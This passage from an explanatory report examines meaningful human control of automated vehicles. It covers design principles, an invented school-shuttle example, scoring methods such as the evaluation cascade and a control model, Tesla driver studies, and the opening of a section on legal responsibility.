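But avoiding collisions is not enough if the car is blocking an ambulance. Waymo told Markey in February that its software can often proceed confidently without the help it requests, but its January filing described cars that waited at dark traffic signals until somebody answered their requests. Those cars needed help to leave the junction, even if not to avoid a crash.

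The blackout therefore supports Cummings's case for regulation. Waymo had an incentive to keep its cars moving, yet it had not prepared for a large power failure, which is foreseeable in a city that plans for earthquakes. Outsiders could not have warned the company that it had too few assistants, because it did not share the relevant numbers. San Francisco has asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and to let cities see where cars stall and for how long. These requests address the problem more directly than a limit on transmission delay would.

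Smith wants the SAE standard to specify how safe a minimal risk condition must be. He thinks Level 3 is arguably the more accurate label for a car that pauses in a traffic lane, where a human driver would not, and waits for a remote assistant. But a Level 3 car needs a fallback who can take over the driving. The assistant cannot do that, and when requests surge, she may not see the one from this car.

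## Which engineering principles follow?

A supervising driver or a remote assistant can control only part of what an automated vehicle does. Much of the rest depends on choices that engineers, managers and road authorities make long before the vehicle sets off. They need to know what to build, which the tracking and tracing conditions do not specify.

Unlike a vehicle's stopping distance, its responsiveness to the relevant people's reasons can't be measured until someone has settled who those people are. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) lists other questions that the conditions leave open, including how software would recognise a moral reason and whether every system has to. Another is whether a vehicle must detect if the person overseeing it understands it, or whether rules about who may do the job are enough. Two engineering teams could accept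 the whole theory, answer these questions differently, and build very different vehicles.

### Four properties

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, who include engineers, philosophers and designers, brainstormed what might satisfy tracking and tracing, then sorted their ideas into four properties.

One principle is called the moral operational design domain. An ordinary operational design domain describes where a system can work, while the moral version also covers where it ought to. A hammer can be used as a weapon, for example, but it ought not to be. Engineers can enforce the physical limits with a geofence, which keeps a vehicle inside a mapped area, or with something like the software that stops pilots from pushing an aircraft beyond its safe limits. Moral limits are harder to enforce because people disagree about them and cannot easily quantify them. People therefore have to decide when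 a system may leave its domain, and sometimes whether to use it at all.

Another property is that people and software represent the task, the surroundings and each other's limits in compatible ways. Mode confusion, for example, can leave a car with nobody steering it. Designers also have to choose how detailed these representations should be. A car may need only a pedestrian's position and path, or it may also need her age and intentions.

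The property concerning authority uses a rule from the engineer Frank Flemisch and colleagues, which can be written as:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

A person should have authority over a task only if she is able to do it, and be responsible for it only if she has that authority. For example, a driver who is allowed to take over at any moment but has lost track of the traffic has more authority than ability. Software can have ability and authority, but Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues assign responsibility only to humans.

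The last property is a set of explicit links between what the system does and the people who are aware of their responsibility for it. A forward link means that a person making a morally important decision knows she is responsible for it, even if software will carry it out. A backward link lets investigators trace an outcome back to the decisions that led to it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may demand more than the original tracing condition, because investigators must be able to inspect the links.

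They consider all four properties necessary but not sufficient. A system that completely lacked one would not be under meaningful human control, and improving any of them should increase control. They developed the list through discussion and illustrated it with automated vehicles and software for screening job applicants. They did not test whether vehicles designed this way behave better.

### Nine principles

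Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, took a different route. He reviewed research on human control in defence, automated driving and health care, compared it with five related ideas, and extracted nine principles. They overlap with the four properties, and both lists are easier to use when grouped by the questions a design team has to answer:

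| Question | Property in Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues | Principles in Calvert |
|---|---|---|
| Where may the vehicle run? | Moral operational design domain | View of the whole system; wide stakeholder involvement |
| What must it recognise? | Compatible representations | Tracking |
| Who can stop it? | Ability, authority and responsibility in proportion | Joint human-machine control; redundancy |
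| What must it record? | Explicit links to responsible people | Tracing; distinction between distal and proximal |
| How should it change? | No separate property | Use in both design and evaluation; distal and proximal updating |

Two of the nine principles, tracking and tracing, are no more specific than the theory they came from. The principles also add redundancy, which means having a backup for a part that may fail. Calvert notes that earlier theory did not include it. The principles about evaluation and updating also matter, because a vehicle that is under control at first may not stay that way when the street or the software changes.

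Calvert suggests that a design team apply the principles in five steps:

1. List the parts of the whole system and sort them into distal and proximal.
2. Identify the people and machines that can operate the vehicle directly, including remote staff.
3. Identify those who influence it from further away, such as designers, trainers and regulators.
4. Work out how each of them exercises control, whether they are able to, and what backup there is.
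5. Check how human reasons enter the software and how people can correct it.

The fifth step is the least developed. Calvert's framework excludes the technical design of software that responds to human reasons, though engineers may find that part the hardest.

### Where a shuttle may run

These ideas are easier to judge when applied to a particular street. Suppose a town plans to run a small driverless shuttle past a primary school, on a street shared with a tram line. The shuttle has no driving seat, and staff monitor it from a control room. This example and its figures are invented.

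The engineers can define the physical domain fairly easily: a mapped route, no snow, and a top speed. For the moral domain, the town has to ask people what they want. The tram company will want the shuttle never to stop on the tracks. Parents might want it off the street when school starts and finishes, but a resident who cannot walk far might need it then. The council could let it run at those times but at a lower speed.

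Engineers can then derive a speed limit from the aim of protecting children. Suppose parked cars hide a child until she is 10 metres ahead. The software takes half a second to react, and the shuttle slows by 2.5 metres per second every second, since harder braking would throw standing passengers over. From a speed of v metres per second, the shuttle needs 0.5v + v²/5 metres to stop. It needs 9 metres at 20 km/h and 18 metres at 30 km/h, so 20 km/h is acceptable but 30 km/h is not.

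If the council removed enough parking for the shuttle to detect a child 20 metres away, 30 km/h would also be acceptable. This is a good reason to look at the whole system, including the street.

Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024), in *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*, recommend adding a safety buffer, which they express as a formula:

Reasons(software) → Reasons(human) + b

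The arrow means that designers should match the aims in the software to human reasons as closely as they can, then add a buffer, b, in case the two still differ. Reasons have no units, so designers can't calculate b from the formula, but they can choose a buffer for a particular task. For example, if they assumed a child would be visible at only 8 metres instead of 10, the shuttle's top speed would fall from about 21 to about 19 km/h.

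An earlier version of that chapter, *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control* (2023), attributes the excellent safety record of driverless metros largely to separate tracks, control rooms, and double doors between platform and train. A town cannot copy all of these measures and keep its street open to other road users, but it could give the shuttle a separate lane beside the tram stop, where the most people cross.

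### What the shuttle must recognise

A tram cannot swerve and needs a long distance to stop. The shuttle therefore has to recognise the tracks and the tram signals, and before it crosses, it has to check that there is room on the far side. Otherwise it could get stuck in a queue with its rear in a tram's path.

It is less obvious whether the shuttle needs to recognise children as children. Children are more likely than adults to run into the road, so labelling them correctly would help the software predict what they do. But the label will sometimes be wrong, so it would be safer for the shuttle to treat everyone near the school as someone who might run. Mistaking a child for a short adult would then do no harm. The Uber crash in Tempe showed the danger of making safety depend on classification.

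Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also want designers to check the assumptions about human behaviour that they build into software. A pedestrian model based on commuters at a station may fit adults well but be useless for seven-year-olds at half past three. The team would need to observe this street at this time of day before trusting the model's predictions.

People also need an accurate understanding of the shuttle. Control room staff should be able to see which objects the software has detected, because a clear video image of a child does not show whether the software has detected her. Tram drivers need to know how the shuttle behaves when its software's estimates are uncertain, and children need a simple signal that it is about to move.

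### Who can stop the shuttle

Several people should be able to stop the shuttle, but they differ in what they can do and what it would be fair to blame them for:

| Person | Ability | Authority | Fair responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Can notice trouble on board, but has no training | Press a stop button | Misusing the button |
| Remote supervisor | Can see the street on a screen, after a delay | Stop one shuttle or all of them | Ignoring an alarm she had time to answer |
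| Operations manager | Knows the shuttle's faults and incident record | Change its hours or withdraw it from service | Running it with a known dangerous fault |
| Council | Can obtain reports and change the street | Suspend permission for the route | Ignoring repeated warnings |

The stop button shows why authority needs limits. If a passenger presses it while the shuttle is crossing the tracks, stopping immediately could leave everyone on board in the path of a tram. The shuttle should clear the tracks before stopping, and a notice beside the button should explain this.

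If the operator's contract made the remote supervisor responsible for preventing a collision with a child who runs into the road, her responsibility would exceed her ability. A bigger button would not enable her to prevent the collision, but the operator could remove the duty from her contract.

Calvert suggests several kinds of backup. A remote supervisor can step in when other controls fail, a user on board can take over, or one piece of software can monitor another. Nobody on this shuttle can drive it, so the town has to rely more on remote supervision and software monitoring. The town might require separate emergency braking that works even if the main software has crashed.

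### What the shuttle records

Suppose the shuttle passes a boy on a scooter with only 40 centimetres to spare. Sensor data can show the distance. To explain why it passed so close, the operator also needs to know which version of the software was running, which rule set the minimum gap, who approved that rule and what reason they gave. With these records, an investigator can trace the near miss back to a decision.

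The forward link has to exist before anything happens. An engineer who sets a minimum gap of 40 centimetres should know that the shuttle will use it outside a school, and that she will have to defend that choice. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues recommend a values hierarchy, a diagram that connects a broad aim to more specific requirements. For the shuttle, it might run from "children are safe" to "children have room to wobble" and then to "leave at least one metre". An engineer who wanted to reduce the metre to 40 centimetres could then see that it was meant to give children room to wobble.

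Even good records will not always identify one decision. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a problem of many things, in which several technologies interact, besides the problem of many hands. A camera, a map and a prediction program could each meet its specification and still together cause the vehicle to leave too little room. The operator would then have to record how the parts affected one another, and someone would have to be responsible for the combination.

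### From a near miss to a change

Suppose the shuttle brakes hard and stops an arm's length from a girl who is running to catch a tram. A good procedure might be:

1. A teacher reports the near miss, and the operator finds the record of it.
2. The record shows that the software expected the girl to stay at the kerb.
3. The operations manager limits the shuttle to 10 km/h whenever a tram is at the stop, starting that afternoon.
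4. Engineers correct the prediction, test the new software on this near miss and on situations the old version handled well, and then release it.
5. The council finds that children run across there because the official crossing is too far from the tram stop, and moves it.
6. The operator tells the teacher what has changed and checks whether hard braking has become rarer.

Calvert and colleagues describe this kind of feedback in a diagram they call an operational process design. The vehicle is at the centre, with its automated system and its driver, if it has one. Events on the street can lead to changes in two ways. Designers may learn of a problem and fix it themselves, or the public may pressure regulators, who then make the designers act.

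The changes that the manager, the engineers and the council made are examples of explicit distal updating, in which people outside the vehicle deliberately change it, its users or its surroundings. Calvert and colleagues contrast this with implicit proximal updating, in which a driver or the software learns from experience in traffic. For instance, a driver who nearly hits the car in front may start to leave a larger gap.

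Learning on the road can also weaken control. If the shuttle learned that crowds part when it edges forward, it might start edging forward outside the school without anyone deciding that it should. Calvert and colleagues think that fully self-driving vehicles may have to learn for themselves, but on a street like this one it would be safer to collect what the shuttle learns and test it before it affects the driving. Deliberate updates also need testing, since Waymo's school-bus fault began with a software release.

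### Three practical cases

Calvert and colleagues apply their diagram to three cases, all involving ordinary cars.

At the end of 2020, Tesla began to allow games on the central screen while a car was moving. The games were officially for passengers, but nothing stopped a driver from playing while the automation was on. NHTSA opened an investigation covering more than half a million cars in late 2021, and Tesla locked the games within a week. In the same year, Mercedes-Benz discovered that some of its cars could show television and internet pages while moving. It reported itself to NHTSA and recalled the cars. Both companies made an explicit distal update, Mercedes-Benz on its own initiative and Tesla after pressure from the media and the regulator. Neither update made supervising a car less boring, so drivers could still become distracted in other ways.

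Driver training is an update to the person. Calvert and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which drivers given only an operating manual took almost ten times as long to give the road their full attention as drivers given specific training. They suggest a short course and a mock exam for people who buy an automated car. They also discuss a General Motors patent application for a car that would coach its driver on the road while the automation learned about her abilities. For the town's shuttle, the equivalent would be training for control-room staff and tram drivers.

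The remaining case is software that learns. Engineers usually give it a narrow, measurable goal, such as detecting objects accurately, and it can meet that goal without serving the human reasons behind the goal. If the shuttle's software correctly detected 99 objects out of 100, its score would be the same whether it had missed a litter bin or a child. Calvert and colleagues want human reasons to shape the goals of each part of the system and the connections between parts. They identify a real problem but do not explain how to write such a goal.

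The diagram is useful for asking who could have acted sooner, but the cases are weak evidence that it would lead to better designs. Almost any correction to a product would fit the diagram, and Tesla and Mercedes-Benz made their changes without using the theory.

Calvert and colleagues want governments to require every manufacturer to have an enforceable plan for meaningful human control. In their white paper, they propose that authorities and manufacturers first go through what-if scenarios together, asking who would be responsible if something went wrong and how to reduce the risk. For the shuttle, they might ask what would happen if the control room lost power while a tram was approaching.

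### Certification instead of an operator

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, thinks the demand for human control may be a distraction. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she proposes "meaningful human certification" instead. Her essay is about weapons, but she argues that driverless cars face the same testing problem.

She begins with how badly people make decisions under pressure. In 1994, US fighter pilots over northern Iraq mistook two American helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. One investigation counted 130 human errors. Many people were in control, but they had little time and poor information. Even a fully attentive person takes about half a second to respond to what they see.

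Cummings therefore wants people to make the important decisions earlier, at two layers. At the strategic layer, a senior person certifies that a target is legitimate and under what conditions. At the design layer, manufacturers and the armed forces that buy from them must prove through rigorous testing that the weapon performs better than people would in similar circumstances. If a weapon ever passed that test, she thinks there would be an obligation to use it.

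For the shuttle, a public official would certify the route and its conditions of use. The manufacturer would have to prove to independent testers that the shuttle dealt with children and trams better than human bus drivers do. Calvert describes certification as also covering the people who oversee a system, so the control-room staff would need licences. Axios' *The case for certifying AVs before they take to the road* (2019) outlined a similar programme of simulations, road tests and outside review, and compared it to the stages of pilot licensing.

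The main advantage of this approach is that it does not depend on the false assumption that an operator watching a screen could save a child who runs into the road.

Calvert replies that certification is part of meaningful human control, not an alternative to it. A certifier is a human with a role in the chain of control, which makes her a distal controller. The machine must still respond to human reasons. He thinks Cummings's argument relies on an earlier version of the concept, from before researchers worked out how to apply it.

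The reply is right that meaningful human control does not require an operator. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had allowed for control by designers in 2018, a year before Cummings's essay. Cummings was mainly criticising the slogan of the campaign against autonomous weapons, which left the kind of control undefined.

Calvert's reply also makes a certifier's powers important. If she approves the shuttle and never hears of it again, she hardly controls it. A new tram timetable could bring crowds across the road at a time she never considered. To remain a controller, she would need to receive the incident records and be able to withdraw the certificate.

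Cummings and Calvert still differ somewhat over evidence. Cummings requires proof that the machine outperforms people, while a team could work through Calvert's five steps without making that comparison. Calvert accepts that certification does more to clarify legal accountability. Neither claims to know how to carry out the tests. Cummings wrote in 2019 that engineers could not predict when image-recognition software would make a mistake, and gave the example of vehicles in unusual positions, such as a school bus on its side. Companies have since gathered far more evidence of how their cars perform on average, but an average over many cities is weak evidence of how the cars will perform on one street with a school and a tram line.

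### How much is enough?

Calvert leaves the amount of redundancy to the designers, who should consider what would happen if control failed and how acceptable that would be. As an invented example, suppose the shuttle has two detection systems, and each fails to detect 1 child in 10,000. If their failures are independent, both will miss only 1 child in 100 million. But if 1 in 100 of the failures has a cause that affects both systems, such as low sun, both will miss about 1 child in a million.

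If children cross in front of the shuttle 100,000 times a year, both systems will fail to detect the same child about once every ten years, rather than once every thousand years. A third camera facing the same sun would add little. Radar, a fence or a lower speed might help more. The principle of redundancy does not determine which of these to choose, or whether one undetected child in ten years is acceptable, given that the shuttle would not always hit that child.

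The same difficulty applies to the four properties. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say that deciding how much of each is enough requires a detailed study of each setting. Involving a wide range of people does not settle disagreements either. The council can listen to the parents and to the resident who cannot walk far, but it still has to choose between them.

The principles can also conflict. Letting more people stop the shuttle adds safeguards, but it also makes it more likely that a stopped shuttle will block the tram. Backups can also weaken responsibility if the engineers rely on the supervisor to notice a fault while she relies on the second detection system. The town should therefore name one person to decide, whenever a backup fails, whether the shuttle stays in service.

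## How can human control be measured?

A town that has added backup brakes to its shuttle and put a manager in charge of it will want to know how much human control it has gained, and a regulator may want to compare human control of two driverless taxis. Researchers connected with Delft University of Technology have developed a rating table for tracing and a mathematical model that covers both tracing and tracking. Each produces a number, but it is not always clear what the number measures.

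### The evaluation cascade

Calvert and colleagues devised the rating table in 2019 and called it an evaluation cascade. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving*, present it as a way to quantify an otherwise purely qualitative judgement. Assessors use a six-point Likert scale, the kind psychologists use in questionnaires to record how strongly something applies. The top score is 5, so the scale presumably starts at 0.

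The procedure works like this:

1. List everyone who might be in control, such as the driver and the designers.
2. Score each of them on four aspects: (A) operational control of the vehicle, (B) involvement in the system, (C) ability to understand and use it, and (D) ability to understand their moral responsibility for it.
3. For each aspect, keep only the highest score.
4. Work down from A to D. At each aspect, compare its highest score with the result from the aspect above, and carry the lower number down.
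5. The number that remains at D is the system's score for tracing.

The published example is a dual-mode car, which either a person or software can drive:

| Aspect | Highest score | Carried down |
|---|---|---|
| A. Operational control | 5 | 5 |
| B. Human involvement | 4 | 4 |
| C. Understanding of the system | 2 | 2 |
| D. Awareness of moral responsibility | 2 | 2 |

The car therefore scores 2 out of 5. Because every step keeps the lower number, the final score is the lowest of the four highest scores. The cascade also shows where control is lost, here at aspect C. Better training alone would not raise the final score, because aspect D would still limit it to 2.

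Santoni de Sio and colleagues state that the highest score should come from the human agents, yet they credit the 5 for operational control to the car's automated system. Counting the software is the only sensible reading for a driverless taxi. If only people counted, the taxi would score about 0 on aspect A and the cascade would carry that 0 through the later aspects, even though the theory of meaningful human control was meant to allow for control without anyone at the wheel. But if software counts, aspect A provides very little information, because either a person or software is driving every moving car.

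### Scoring a driverless taxi

Suppose assessors apply the cascade to a driverless taxi with one designer and one remote assistant. All the scores are invented.

| Aspect | Software | Designer | Remote assistant | Highest | Carried down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Operational control | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| B. Human involvement | – | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| C. Understanding of the system | – | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
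| D. Awareness of moral responsibility | – | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The taxi scores 4 out of 5, twice as much as the dual-mode car. But the designer has the understanding and the assistant has the moral awareness, and tracing was supposed to rule out cases where no one person has both. Suppose the software sometimes fails to recognise a lowered barrier. The designer knows this but thinks crashes are a matter for the company's lawyers. The assistant would demand that the company stop the taxis, but she has never heard of the fault.

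The assessors can avoid this problem by scoring each person separately before they compare people. They can leave out aspect A, since nobody needs to be driving. The designer's lowest score is then 1, for moral awareness, and the assistant's is also 1, for understanding. The taxi gets the better of these two scores, which is 1 out of 5.

The two methods use the same scores in a different order:

- Cascade: find the highest score for each aspect, then take the lowest of these.
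- Person first: find the lowest score for each person, then take the highest of these.

The person-first score is never higher than the cascade score, because the highest score on each aspect is taken from a group that includes the person who does best overall. The two scores are equal when one person is strong enough on every aspect, and the person-first score is lower when people are strong on different aspects.

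The cascade score can also fail to reflect an improvement. Suppose the company appoints a safety manager who scores 3 on aspects B, C and D. The person-first score rises from 1 to 3, because one person now has a reasonable amount of everything tracing requires. The cascade score stays at 4, because she does not exceed the highest existing score on any aspect. A company using the cascade to guide its design would see no benefit in hiring her.

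Santoni de Sio and colleagues take the highest score because, if one agent performs an aspect perfectly, control may already be guaranteed. This is plausible within a single aspect, since a car needs only one competent driver at a time. But it does not justify combining one person's knowledge with another's conscience, and in the same article they define tracing as requiring at least one person who has both. They also call the table "a compressed concept version" that users can expand, so scoring each person first would be a correction consistent with the theory.

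### Three crashes, person by person

*Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2020), from the same research group, had already judged people separately. It examined the Tempe crash and two Tesla crashes, one with a lorry in Florida in 2016 and one with a parked police car in California in 2018. It assessed whether the drivers or the designers satisfied tracing, but gave no scores.

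Calvert and colleagues thought the drivers should have understood that others might hold them responsible. However, research on attention suggested that the drivers could not monitor the automation well enough for their role, and it was doubtful that they understood this. The designers knew the limits of their systems, since the manufacturers warned drivers about them. But Calvert and colleagues took the companies' disclaimers as a sign that the designers did not fully see themselves as responsible. They concluded that neither group satisfied both parts of tracing, which left a gap in control.

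The cascade could have hidden this gap by combining the designers' understanding with the drivers' moral awareness. The person-by-person analysis is therefore more faithful to the theory, but its evidence about the designers is weak, because a disclaimer shows only how a company wants to limit its liability, and an engineer there might still worry about the crashes.

*How to ensure control of cooperative vehicle and truck platoons* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2021) also analysed control separately for each human agent in a platoon, a group of lorries that use automation to drive close together.

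Even the person-first method leaves out authority, the power to stop or change the system, which the responsible person also needs. Assessors could add it as a fifth aspect.

### A mathematical model for city traffic

The cascade covers only tracing. In *A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving*, Calvert and Mecacci (2020) tried to put tracking and tracing into one set of equations that a car could use to make decisions in mixed urban traffic.

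They begin with components of the traffic system, using categories from Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues (2019), in *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems*:

| Category | Components |
|---|---|
| Driver | State, such as stress or distraction; perception; goals, plans and moral understanding |
| Vehicle | Sensors; data from other vehicles and the road; pedals and steering; automated driving system |
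| Infrastructure | Layout of roads and junctions; road sensors; traffic signals |
| Environment | Urban surroundings and weather |

Tracking is divided into agents and their reasons. The agents range from the driver to society as a whole, and the reasons range from a plan to change lanes to regulations and moral norms. Tracing is divided into moral awareness on one side and knowledge and capacity on the other. Knowledge comes from training and experience, including informal sources such as the car's manual.

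Calvert and Mecacci acknowledge that quantifying all of this would be impossible, so they model a single situation. A Level 4 car comes up behind a cyclist on a two-way street and has to decide when to overtake. The cyclist rides at 4 metres per second and weaves from side to side, partly at random. The car's target speed is 12 metres per second. The computer simulation runs 200 times, with up to 60 seconds for each attempt.

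### The main equations

The overall score is a sum:

control = tracking + tracing

tracking = S + D

tracing = K × C

S measures how well the car satisfies the reason to be safe, and D measures how well it satisfies the driver's reason to finish the trip quickly. K stands for knowledge and C for capacity. The letters are simpler than those in the published version, but the structure is the same.

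Safety depends on space and speed:

S = [log(a₁w/v) + log(a₂u/v)] / b

Here w is the sideways gap between the car and the cyclist, u is the gap between the car and the centre line, and v is the car's speed. The parameters a₁ and a₂ are both 1, and b is 5. The model changes any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1.

The score for a quick trip has two parts:

D = c₁ × g(T) + (1 − c₁) × (1 − |v − v₀|/v₀)

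T is the time taken to pass the cyclist, and g is a root function that falls as T rises and has its own sensitivity setting. v₀ is the desired speed. c₁ is set to 0.8, so time counts four times as much as speed.

Knowledge grows with practice:

K = d₁ + (1 − d₁) × (1 − 1/f(k))

The number of times the car has met the cyclist is k, and f is a function that increases with k at an adjustable rate. The starting level d₁ is 0.4, and K approaches 1 as k increases.

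Capacity depends on the car's record:

C = d₂ + (1 − d₂) × (1 − qn/k)

With the chosen settings, d₂ = 0.5 and q = 2, the formula simplifies to C = 1 − n/k, where n is the number of bad overtakes so far and k is the total number of overtakes. A car that has made 10 bad overtakes out of 200 has a capacity of 0.95.

Finally, the car overtakes when:

2 × K × C × S > D

Calvert and Mecacci explain that the 2 only balances the two sides and has no physical meaning. D falls as the car waits, so the car will overtake at a lower safety score. Experience also lowers the score required, by raising K × C. When D is 0.4, for example, a car with a K × C of 0.4 will overtake only if S is above 0.5, but once its K × C has risen to 1, it will overtake if S is above 0.2.

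### What happened in the simulation

With more encounters, the car made fewer bad overtakes, passed the cyclist sooner and received a higher control score. It learned partly by adding a centimetre to the gap it aimed for after each bad overtake.

An overtake was bad if the cyclist moved into the car's path. The gap between them could shrink to zero, which would mean a collision unless the car took evasive action. But the simulated car never reassessed an overtake once it had begun. A real car could not learn about cyclists this way on a public street. Calvert and Mecacci present the case as a demonstration of the method and warn against reading much into the absolute numbers.

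The safety formula also seems inconsistent with the simulation. With the stated settings, S can be above 0 only if the product of the two gaps in metres exceeds the square of the speed. At 12 metres per second, the square is 144, while the simulated lane leaves 1.2 metres of free width. As written, the formula would always make S equal to 0, and the car would never overtake. The simulation presumably used different units or an additional term.

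A more basic problem is that the model's measure of tracing doesn't measure any person and is closer to a measure of the car's driving experience. K goes up whenever the car meets the cyclist again, and C reflects how often its overtakes go wrong. Both could reach nearly 1 even if everyone at the manufacturer had forgotten how the software worked. The equations leave out moral awareness because Calvert and Mecacci assume that drivers or designers are already aware of their role.

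The way the scores are combined matters too. Consider two cars with invented results:

| | Safety (S) | Quick trip (D) | Tracing (K × C) | Control score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious car | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Hasty car | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.9 |

The hasty car scores higher, although it is far less safe. Calvert and Mecacci say that they chose addition and equal weights arbitrarily and know of no evidence for or against these choices. They multiply knowledge by capacity, because each is useless without the other. By the same reasoning, a high score for tracing should not make up for a failure of tracking, since the theory requires both.

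### Data and assumptions

The model draws on earlier research for its general structure, but not on measurements of traffic for its numbers:

| Part of the model | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Components and the links between them | Literature in psychology, philosophy and vehicle engineering |
| Shape of the equations | Reasoned choices, many of them arbitrary |
| Settings | Arbitrary starting values, adjusted until the model was stable |
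| Cyclist's movements | An invented wave with random variation |
| Moral awareness | Assumed to be present |
| Laws, norms and social values | Left out as too complex |

Adjusting a model's settings until it is stable, rather than fitting it to observations, makes the simulation run smoothly but does not show that cyclists or drivers behave as the equations predict.

Researchers could fill some of these gaps by filming real overtakes and asking cyclists how safe they felt at different distances, which would give S a basis in evidence. Society's values are much harder to quantify. Calvert and Mecacci expect that anyone who attaches numbers to them will have to make arbitrary choices or use psychological questionnaires, and that the numbers will change over time. They also argue that human control can have no theoretical maximum, which would mean that even 5 out of 5 on the cascade is not complete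 control. They therefore think it makes most sense to compare a system with another system or with its own past.

### Would two assessors agree?

A score is of little use if it depends mainly on who gives it. Two assessors could easily disagree about how well a remote assistant understands her moral responsibility, especially if one has interviewed her and the other has only read her contract.

The percentage of cases on which assessors agree can be misleading, because some agreement happens by chance. Suppose two assessors each pass 80 of 100 systems and give the same verdict on 80 of the 100. If they had passed systems at random at the same rate, they would have agreed on about 68. Cohen's kappa, a common measure that corrects for chance, is (80 − 68)/(100 − 68), or about 0.38, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Assessors would therefore need shared examples of what a score of 2 or 4 means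 before anyone relied on their scores.

The cascade only compares Likert scores, which is safer than adding them up because the step from 1 to 2 may differ in size from the step from 4 to 5. It still assumes that a 3 for understanding is comparable to a 3 for moral awareness. The 2020 model makes a stronger assumption, because it adds safety to travel time as if they had a common unit.

### Evidence from Tesla drivers

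Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) write in *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* that much of the earlier work on measuring human control used hypothetical situations or past crashes. They returned to the interviews with 99 Tesla drivers, this time to assess both tracking and tracing.

For tracking, they looked at four safety features: automatic emergency braking, collision warnings, blind-spot monitoring and lane departure avoidance. They checked whether each feature behaved as Tesla says it should and whether the driver felt safe or trusted it. Both were true in over 80 per cent of the instances they found for blind-spot monitoring and lane departure avoidance. The share was lower for emergency braking and collision warnings. They found no instances in which a driver viewed a feature positively when it failed to work as intended.

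That last result contrasts with the 2024 study of the same interviews, in which some drivers felt safe even when the car had not done what they expected. The two findings are compatible because the studies looked at different functions, and one compared the car with the driver's expectations while the other compared it with the manufacturer's description. But they show how much the result depends on the standard that researchers choose.

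For tracing, Suryana and colleagues turned Tesla's instructions into three criteria:

- Knowledge: the driver stays alert and keeps both hands on the wheel.
- Capability: she is able to take corrective action.
- Moral awareness: she maintains responsibility for operating the car.

They found that drivers did not always follow the safety instructions, and that tracing also depended on the drivers' confidence and which Tesla system they used.

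These criteria are easy to apply, but a driver could meet them without understanding what the software can do. For example, a driver could keep both hands on the wheel and obey every other instruction without knowing that the car might miss a stationary lorry. The researchers also chose the driver as the accountable person because Tesla assigns responsibility to drivers. An assessment that starts by accepting the company's division of responsibility cannot show whether that division is fair. It may give a good score to a system that makes the driver a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they had little control over.

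Drivers' own reports can also mislead, as the 2026 simulator study suggested, so researchers need to compare them with what people actually do.

### Checking scores against crashes

If a high score is supposed to mean a safer car, researchers could compare scores with crash rates, but they would need data from a great deal of driving. Suppose one fleet averages one injury crash per million miles and a fleet with a better score averages half that rate. After 4 million miles each, we would expect four crashes and two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After 40 million miles each, we would expect 40 and 20, which would be hard to explain by chance. A large taxi company could provide that much data, unlike a town with one shuttle. The fleets might also differ in their sensors, speeds or streets, any of which could explain the difference in crash rates.

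Studying only crashes does not solve this problem. The three cases in the 2020 analysis show that control can be missing when a crash happens, but it may also have been missing on thousands of uneventful trips. Calvert and colleagues note that a crash need not mean that anyone had lost control, and that human drivers might not have prevented these three.

Crash rates would be an incomplete test of human control, because an automated taxi could be very safe even if nobody at the company understood it or would take responsibility for it.

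It would be better to test tracking and tracing directly than to have someone guess at a number between 0 and 5. To test tracking, a road authority could lower the speed limit on a sample of streets and measure how many cars slow down, and how soon. To test understanding, assessors could ask the responsible manager what the taxi would do in 50 situations and compare her answers with a simulation. As an exercise, they could also report a dangerous fault to her and time how long she takes to get the taxis off the road.

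Moral awareness is the hardest to test, because a person can say she accepts responsibility without meaning it. Checking what she did after earlier incidents may be more useful.

### Moral choices inside the numbers

A score can also conceal who made a moral decision. When the 2020 model gives safety and a quick trip equal weight, a small loss of safety for the cyclist can be offset by an equal gain in the driver's score. A council might reject that trade if someone described it in words, but it is easy to overlook in an equation. Calvert and Mecacci are open about their choices, but a company advertising a control score might be less open about its own.

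Companies would also have a reason to raise their scores at little expense. Suppose the remote assistant in the taxi example had at first scored only 1 for moral awareness, giving the taxi a total of 1 on the cascade. The company then holds a one-hour course telling assistants that they may be blamed for crashes. This raises both her moral awareness score and the taxi's total to 4. The course makes her easier to blame, but it teaches her nothing about the software and gives her no more power over it.

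Quantifying people's reasons can still be useful to engineers, since software needs some way to compare reasons. In the Delft doctoral dissertation *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana (2026) holds that designers need ways to identify the relevant people and quantify their reasons. But Suryana also describes meaningful human control as a principle to guide design, not as an end-state. This view fits better with using a score to find a design's weakest point than with using one to certify that a car is under human control.

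A regulator should therefore ask for the individual scores and the reasons for them, as well as the total. In the taxi example, the individual scores show that the designer does not feel responsible and the assistant does not understand the software. The company can address both problems, but a regulator who saw only "4 out of 5" could conclude that little needs to change.

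## Whom does the law hold responsible?

An assessor can give a driverless taxi a low score for tracing if nobody both understands it and answers for it. But when a crash injures a cyclist, a court still has to decide who pays. Legislators have therefore had to hold people or companies responsible in the driver's place, whether or not they have much control over the taxi.

Legal responsibility takes several forms. Traffic and criminal law punish people for breaking rules. Civil law makes someone compensate the victim, sometimes even if that person did nothing wrong. Regulators can also impose duties in advance, such as keeping records, and stop a company from operating if it neglects them. In an ordinary car, the driver bears most of these responsibilities. When software is driving, each can fall to a different person or company.

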